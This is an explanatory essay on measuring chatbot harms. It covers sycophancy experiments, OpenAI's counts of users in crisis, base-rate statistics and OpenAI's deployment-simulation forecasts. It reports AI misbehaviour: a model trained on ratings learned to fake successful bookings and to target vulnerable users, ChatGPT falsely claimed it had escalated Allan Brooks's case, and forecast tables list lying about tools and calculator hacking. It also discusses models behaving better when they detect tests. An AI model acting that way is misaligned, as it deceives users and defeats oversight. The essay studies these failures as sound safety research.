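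In July, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), which accepted that the experiments showed cause and effect but questioned the human baselines. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that popular online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they also flatter each other. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues replied that many users expect a neutral outside opinion from a chatbot, so strangers with no stake in the dispute are a reasonable standard. They had also found similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit users. Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but it does not affect the three experiments, because those compared two chatbots.

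Later studies added the missing neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise, so this doesn't contradict the *Science* paper, but it suggests that the critical chatbot caused some of the effect found there.

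Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Participants found the flattering chatbot more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one throughout, but over those weeks they were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They found no sign that participants spent less time with others. The most likely explanation in their data is that the people in participants' lives no longer seemed much more understanding than the chatbot.

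A user's satisfaction with a product can differ from their welfare, meaning how well their life is going. A company that asked for a rating after every session would have recorded three weeks of success. It would have had to ask about the user's friends to detect the harm.

Flattery may not even be necessary for good ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, to discuss politics or get feedback on emails they had written. Separately, they tested how often each version gave correct answers when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong one:

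| Version | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% |

Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, including a mildly flattering version. But they did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the one without special instructions. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra praise. Ratings also did not distinguish a version that was right 60% of the time under pressure from one that was right 9% of the time, although most participants were not asking factual questions and had little chance to notice. The accurate version had no detectable advantage in the quality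 of the final emails or in how often people changed their opinions, so its low ratings did not obscure a large benefit on either measure.

### What happens when ratings become a training signal

If users reward harmful answers, training on their ratings should produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this reasoning and found a weaker effect than one might fear. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which they would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model to pick the best of two answers, the best of four, and so on, because picking from a larger set simulates heavier training.

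The share of disempowering answers barely changed, which suggests that this standard preference model neither strongly rewarded nor discouraged them. Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favor these answers as the raters apparently did. This is good evidence against the idea that thumbs-up ratings lead directly to harmful behavior in Anthropic's models. It is less reassuring about the habits Claude already has, because a neutral signal does nothing to remove them. The grader in this test was also inconsistent, and random errors would make a weak preference in either direction harder to detect.

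Training directly on users' ratings is riskier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before OpenAI released its sycophantic update. For ethical and practical reasons, they used other language models to simulate users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, talked to these simulated users and received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on the rated conversations and repeated the process.

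Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip.

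In another scenario, simulated users talked about temptations such as drugs, and only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their character descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average ratings are almost useless for detecting this. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of the chatbot both before and after training, while approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 50% to 100%. Overall approval would then rise from 69.6% to 70.6%, which looks like a small improvement.

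Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change either, because they didn't contain the cues that triggered it. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the chatbot's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harm. A model that flattered only the most dependent 2% of users would have produced far fewer screenshots than OpenAI's April update did.

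The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers made the vulnerable users easy to spot, often by describing them as gullible, and decided in advance what those users would reward. The models were also small even for 2024. But the mechanism requires only a few users who reward harmful answers and some clue to who they are, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has many such clues.

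### Better uses of ratings, and what to add to them

Ratings remain useful for problems that users can see. Someone whose code won't run knows that the answer was wrong and can say so. People also notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. A thumbs-down on a refusal shows that the user wanted an answer, though not whether the chatbot should have given one. The Claude study shows that a company can also learn of users' regret when they come back and express it. But penalizing visible errors also rewards hiding them, as in the booking experiment, so it is safer to use such ratings to find faults for engineers to investigate than to train on them directly.

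A company would detect more regret if it surveyed users later. It could ask a random sample, including users who never click a rating button, what they did with the advice and whether they would follow it again. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea to training by simulating the consequences of an answer before the evaluator rates it. The paper includes a theoretical argument that such hindsight generally brings the trained model closer to what users really want. But the simulation has to predict the consequences correctly, which is hardest for the personal decisions where harm is most likely.

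A random follow-up would also need to be very large. Severe action distortion occurs in 1 in 6,000 conversations, so a survey about 10,000 of them would include one or two cases. The company could find cases more efficiently by using a grader to pick out risky conversations and surveying more of those, alongside a random sample for comparison. Some of these users are in crisis, so the company would need their consent and a plan for helping them.

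Delayed ratings do little to reveal when a conversation has supported a false belief, because a man who wrongly thinks his colleagues are spying on him may still think so in a month. In these cases, someone outside the conversation has to compare what Claude said with the evidence. That could be a clinician who reads conversations with the users' permission, or a grader that clinicians have checked.

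Some harms don't show up in any single conversation, and comparing people's lives with and without the product is a better way to measure them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than 30 assistants. Most used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Those who stopped for two weeks became about a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and saw more people in person. Some had started asking friends or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

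The effect was small, and the researchers found no change in mood or general well-being. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect answers about loneliness. The difference was still there two weeks after the trial, but the researchers could reach only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group, so differences in who replied may have influenced that result. Even so, the trial measured something that thumbs ratings could not, because a person who gets a good answer from ChatGPT has no reason to mark it down for replacing a conversation with a colleague.

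## Counting ChatGPT users in mental-health crisis

A user in crisis may rate a harmful conversation highly or not rate it at all, so a company that wants to know how many such users it has must search the conversations themselves. OpenAI did this with a sample of ChatGPT conversations after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the results that October, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users:

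| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the message figure covers more than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

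One person can appear in more than one row. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* puts the number of users with signs of serious emergencies at roughly three million, apparently by adding the rows. Depending on the overlap, the real total could be from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially. The British newspaper The Observer still used them in an April 2026 investigation, republished as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported better answers in internal tests but no new count of users in crisis. If the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, growth to 900 million weekly users would have raised their number from 560,000 to 630,000.

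### How OpenAI labelled the conversations

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each kind of crisis and good and bad ways for ChatGPT to respond. The Observer reports that the company has not disclosed how it defines or detects delusions linked to AI. A member of OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being told the newspaper that even the council did not know how the company reached the psychosis figure.

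More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work by writing ideal answers, rating ChatGPT's answers and giving advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. These figures measure agreement about answers, so they don't verify the number of users in crisis. OpenAI did not report how often clinicians agreed on whether a user showed signs of psychosis.

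Agreement of 71% to 77% is modest. Two people who each called half the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so this range is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. People can also disagree about answers that OpenAI considers good. In one of its examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT encourages them to connect with others, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that this question invites a user who may be dependent on the chatbot to compliment it.

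### Why rare cases are hard to count

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations involve a real crisis. A grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real crisis | 1,000 | 900 |
| No crisis | 999,000 | 4,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,895 |

The grader flags 0.59% of all conversations, almost six times the true share, and only 900 of its 5,895 flags (15%) are correct. The grader is fairly accurate, but harmless conversations are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. OpenAI acknowledges this base-rate problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

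A company that knows its grader's error rates can still recover the true share. If *p* is the true share, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of conversations that the grader flags is

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*) = (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%

The weakness of this correction is that it subtracts two numbers that are nearly equal. A small mistake about the false-alarm rate therefore has a large effect on the answer. Here the true rate is 0.5%, but the company may believe something else:

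| False-alarm rate the company assumes | Share of crises it calculates |
|---|---|
| 0.40% | 0.21% |
| 0.45% | 0.16% |
| 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 0.55% | 0.04% |
| 0.60% | Less than zero |

An error in the assumed detection rate matters much less. If the company assumes the grader catches 80% of cases instead of 90%, its estimate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 76,000 harmless conversations, and the estimated share of conversations that involve a crisis could still be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. Checking flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and find that about 150 involve a real crisis, the company knows that the real cases it has flagged make up about 0.09% of all conversations. To estimate the total, it also needs the probability that a real crisis gets flagged,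 which is hard to measure because missed cases are rare. In the example, there are 100 among almost a million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer reading those at random would find about one in every 10,000.

OpenAI did not say whether its percentages are raw or corrected. The share of false alarms also depends on whether a company counts messages or people. Imagine a million users who send 25 messages each in a week, and a grader that flags 2,500 of the 25 million messages. Of these, 2,000 come from 200 people in crisis, 10 from each. The other 500 are false alarms, one each from 500 other people. Then 80% of the flags are correct, but 500 of the 700 flagged users are not in crisis. These invented numbers match both of OpenAI's published figures for psychosis and mania, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users, yet the true share of users in crisis in this example is only 0.02%.

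The real share could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, since the grader misses some cases and some people in crisis never mention it to ChatGPT. The number is probably not tiny, since even 0.02% would be 160,000 people a week. But the uncertainty makes it hard to detect a trend, because a slightly stricter grader could make the number of crises appear to halve. OpenAI says that future measurements may not be directly comparable.

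### Distress, bad answers and harm

OpenAI's percentages estimate how many users are in distress, not how many of them got a bad answer or were harmed by one.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made answers that fell short of its guidelines 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. These estimates come from real use, but OpenAI published only the relative changes, not how common such answers were before the update. If 20% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning had received a bad answer each week, a 65% reduction would leave 84,000 still receiving one, compared with 8,400 if the starting share were 2%. Answers that fell short could also range from ones that omitted a helpline number to ones that encouraged a delusion.

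OpenAI's test scores can't fill this gap. The updated model met the guidelines in 92% of difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This choice of cases also favours the new model, because even a model that failed just as often, but on different cases, would score better on a test made from the old model's failures. The clinicians' reviews are better evidence of improvement. The clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in mental-health conversations, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance.

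The third quantity, harm, is a difference between two outcomes:

harm caused = bad outcomes with the chatbot − bad outcomes the same people would have had without it

A conversation log may record what a person wrote on Tuesday, but not whether they went to hospital on Friday or what would have happened if they had never used ChatGPT. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's published figure of 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, whether ChatGPT causes or prevents signs of psychosis or mania. If 0.06% of users would have shown these signs in a given week without ChatGPT, it would account for 80,000 of the 560,000 people, but if 0.08% would have, it would be preventing 80,000 cases.

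### Would these users have been in distress anyway?

OpenAI argues that mental-health symptoms are present in every society, so some conversations with ChatGPT will include them as its user base grows. The company has made a related argument in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In a statement on the case, OpenAI said that its response to the suit included difficult facts about Raine's mental health and life circumstances, and that the complaint had quoted parts of the chats that needed more context.

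Chatbots may also help some people. A contributor to the online discussion *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* points to a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of chatbot users said, unprompted, that the chatbot had kept them from attempting suicide. The data are from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody can verify what those users would have done without the chatbot, though the same doubt applies to people who say a chatbot made them ill.

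Critics reply that a chatbot's design can cause harm. The Observer investigation describes Jim, a British sign-maker who spent hours a day talking to xAI's chatbot Grok and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. He had a history of trauma and addiction but not of psychosis, and his doctors now believe that prolonged chatbot use led to the episode. The Human Line, a support group, has collected 376 reports of psychiatric emergencies from chatbot users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Clinicians also told them that OpenAI may understate the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. A flattering chatbot might cause a crisis in members of this group who are not already in one.

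Collections of cases like these show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Moore and colleagues (2026) labelled messages from delusional conversations one by one, which helps to show what chatbots do in them. But they chose conversations that had gone wrong, so their results can't show how often that happens.

Comparing chatbots gives a better argument against OpenAI's position. According to the Observer, Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York, gave five models the same increasingly delusional conversation from a simulated user. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not, and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. Because the conversation was the same each time, the differences came from the models. The test didn't measure harm to real people, but it shows that a company can change how its chatbot treats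 someone who is already unwell, and a user's existing illness doesn't excuse a company whose chatbot makes it worse.

To measure the harm, researchers would need data from outside the chat, such as hospital admissions, diagnoses or deaths. They would also need a comparison group of similar people. Comparing heavy users with light users would be a poor substitute. In OpenAI's month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, but heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

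When a company replaces a model, it could get a fairer comparison by switching users over in random order across several weeks and, with their consent, comparing the medical records of those who switched early and late. This would not keep anyone on the old model longer than an ordinary gradual release does. Psychiatric admissions are rare, so the groups would have to be as large as in an A/B test for any other rare harm. The trial also could not show how either model compares with using no chatbot.

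OpenAI also cannot simply compare its estimates over time, because it was not yet searching for distress when GPT-4o was at its most sycophantic, and the published estimates begin after GPT-5 had replaced that model. OpenAI could run the same grader on the earlier conversations if it still has a suitable sample. But a change in the number of users with signs of distress could still reflect changes in who was using ChatGPT and what they chose to tell it.

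### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation, or about 14 hours a day, and came out of the delusion after about three weeks with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. In ordinary usage figures, he would have looked like an exceptionally engaged customer.

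Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler writes that OpenAI's own safety tools, automatic graders it had developed with MIT and released publicly, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the tools classified more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

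Adler ran the graders himself, months after the conversation. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them, and Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His test shows that the graders could detect a case he already knew had gone badly, but not how many ordinary conversations they would also flag. OpenAI could have reduced false alarms by combining signals, since few people both talk to a chatbot for 14 hours a day and receive constant agreement.

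When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, and later that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that staff would review a high-severity incident. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation for human review and cannot detect whether any automatic system has flagged it. The false assurance could also have done harm, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

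Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. After an automated exchange, he got a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He then asked for his case to go to the company's safety or legal staff. The reply discussed chatbots' mistakes in general terms and encouraged him to click thumbs-down on bad answers. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, also failed to get him help.

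This failure is harder to excuse than a missed flag because Brooks had identified the troubling conversation himself and explained what was wrong with it, while a grader has to find one among thousands of harmless ones. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI because it receives an enormous number of support requests and employs many people who are not trained to deal with a crisis. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

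### From a flag to help

A flag protects a user only if something useful follows from it in time:

chance of protection = chance of a flag × chance that someone acts on it in time × chance that the action helps

If a grader flags 90% of crises, staff respond to 20% of those flags in time, and half of those responses help, the system protects 9% of the people in crisis. A perfect grader would raise that only to 10%.

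Reading the flags takes many reviewers. At five minutes per case, one reviewer can read 480 in a 40-hour week. Reviewing the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning would take 2,500 full-time reviewers, even with no false alarms. If only 15% of flags were correct, as in the earlier example, it would take almost 17,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. Even a small shortfall soon causes delays. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and the staff read 900, the backlog after a month is 3,000, and a new flag waits more than three days unless someone moves it to the front.

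OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and may contact the police about an imminent threat. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Another reason for caution is that an intervention can itself go badly. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizoaffective disorder who told ChatGPT about violent plans in April 2025. Its first replies appeared to encourage him. Its safety filters activated only later, and it then urged him to get help. The same day, Taylor's father called the police, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

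ChatGPT can automatically suggest a helpline, encourage a break or pass the conversation to a safer model within seconds, without waiting for a reviewer. Many false alarms are acceptable with these responses, because showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little damage, while sending the police to their home could do a lot. But automatic responses work best when a crisis is obvious, and Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that mental-health risk in chatbot use develops over time. To address this kind of problem, OpenAI introduced short notes in 2026 that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The tests measured only what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show what happened to anyone afterwards.

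A conversation with ChatGPT is sometimes the only warning that someone is in crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but attributed this to her job search.

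OpenAI has since added ways to alert someone close to the user. Parents can receive an alert if their teenager seems to be planning self-harm. In May 2026 the company introduced a similar feature for a contact the user chooses. *When the Chat Window Watches Back* notes that this alert does not include what the user wrote, which protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact to judge how urgent the situation is.

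Outsiders can test such a system by using a test account to send messages that should trigger an alert, then checking whether one arrives. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers an October report that found the parental alerts had failed. The same month, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested the version for teenagers and found failures in five key areas. Test accounts can reveal a broken alert before a family has to rely on it, but they can't show how many teenagers are in danger.

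## OpenAI's deployment simulation: predicting failure rates and checking them after release

Test accounts, complaints and searches of old conversations all find failures after a product's release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to estimate failure rates before release, by having a new model continue old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) outlines the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains it in full. Two of that paper's authors earlier ran the experiment that trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings.

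### How the simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 while people are still using GPT-5.2. The simulation has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after removing identifying details, and delete everything that came after each message.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of failure that nobody is tracking yet.
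4. Settle on a grader for each kind of failure and count the answers it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare.

Most safety tests, including OpenAI's mental-health tests, use prompts chosen because they are likely to cause trouble, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations can be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use directly.

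The fifth step makes this stronger evidence than most deployment data, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong, whereas a company choosing a figure after release can pick a reassuring one. OpenAI suggests publishing both the forecasts and the results in its system cards, so readers can judge how much to trust the next forecast.

However, the forecast and the check use the same graders. If a grader misses nine failures in ten, both figures will be ten times too low and will still match. A good match therefore shows that OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, but it doesn't show that the graders are right. For some kinds of deception, the graders rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If future models' chains of thought reveal less of their reasoning, those graders will miss more deception.

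### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

The sample covers only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of these models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, API use, and conversations with attached files. The measured rates may be wrong for a business that runs GPT-5.4 unattended, or for someone who uploads a medical report. The sample may also underrepresent sensitive subjects, because people may choose temporary chats to discuss them.

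For the first three models, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main GPT-5.4 results use these later forecasts, which were made without knowing the outcome but too late to inform the decision to release. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation. Outsiders can follow these changes because the forecasts were on record.

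OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from its existing tests, which use difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. The other assumed that each type of failure would be as common with the new model as with the old one.

Across all 20 kinds of failure, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes, meaning those in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. The difficult prompts cover only forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material. For those kinds of failure, there were 13 large changes. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%).

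The comparison covers only thirteen cases. The two methods disagreed on five of them, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change. Those three are also the least certain, because a rate of 2 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 conversations is only about four failures.

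### Where the forecasts failed

A forecast that rates would not change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but it was no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, it came closer for 8. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those cases. It also depends on knowing which rates changed, which nobody knows before a release.

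A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often a predicted change really happens. For eight kinds of failure, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed at least 1.5-fold from the rate measured for GPT-5.2. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of the eight. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 answers:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
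|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst miss is in the last row, calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low.

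Across three releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation overstates the simulation's accuracy because some failures are always far more common than others. Across all 20 rates in the table for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gave about 0.87.

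To find the causes of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real failure rates, so any gap must come from the artificial setting. They compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of changes in what users ask. The artificial setting caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

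One likely reason is that the simulation generated answers with different software from ChatGPT's. OpenAI says it has since fixed this. Another is that web searches and other tools return different results at different times. These problems are easier to solve than predicting what people will ask, so the method may well improve, but the only way to confirm that is to check its forecasts for later releases.

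Failure rates also depend on what users ask. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations for future forecasts.

The simulation also replaces only one answer in each conversation. Allan Brooks's delusion grew over three weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT. If a new model were more likely to start such a spiral, the simulation might reveal one flattering answer but would not show where it led. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though that is weak evidence about harms that take weeks to develop.

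### Finding failures nobody was looking for

OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025 without a test for sycophancy, so a forecast limited to known failures might have missed the problem. The 20 kinds of failure in the 2026 study still do not include flattery itself, only related ones such as reinforcing delusions. The automatic search in the third step is meant to find failures missing from the list.

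The search has had one success so far, and it was retrospective. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it in a simulation of that model before release. The earlier conversations did not have to contain the fault, because the new model produced it when answering them.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 2.9 answers per 100,000. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The search of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, but this rules out one occurring at that rate only if the search reliably detects anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence that it does is thin because it comes from a single, fairly common fault.

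### Why ordinary conversations are hard to recognise as tests

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that models rarely mistake them for tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the actual tests. It often recognized tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a particular file. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

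Evaluation awareness could make a measured failure rate much too low. For example, a model might fail once in 1,000 answers when it does not classify a conversation as a test, and never when it does. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, it will fail on them once in 100,000 answers. If it also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will fail in real use about once in 1,050 answers. The tests would then make the model look almost 100 times safer than it is. A simulation would give the right rate if the model also classified 5% of the simulated conversations as tests.

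That example assumes that a model acts on every suspicion. In the experiment, GPT-5.2 recognised tests when asked, but it may not have considered the question unprompted. Mentions of being tested for alignment appeared in its reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 27% of tests designed to provoke scheming. None appeared in tests of ability such as maths and coding problems, even though those were just as easy to recognise.

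The comparison also left out one clue that a capable model might notice, which is that the earlier answers in a conversation do not sound like its own. GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but before a real release, a new model continues conversations that users had with an older one.

Ordinary conversations also contain few opportunities for serious harm. A model asked for a recipe, for example, has no chance to sabotage anything. A low failure rate in such conversations is therefore good evidence about everyday behaviour but weak evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, especially if the model behaves well for strategic reasons. Written tests can create those situations, but models can more easily recognise them as tests.

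AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, have more such opportunities but are harder to simulate. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions of its employees working with coding agents.

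At first, a GPT-5.4 judge shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. That raised the figure to 49.5%. The team had tuned the imitation against this kind of judge, so a different judge might still notice differences. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

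### One failure in 10 million

A random sample also has a limit that better simulation cannot remove. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a sample of 1 million contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

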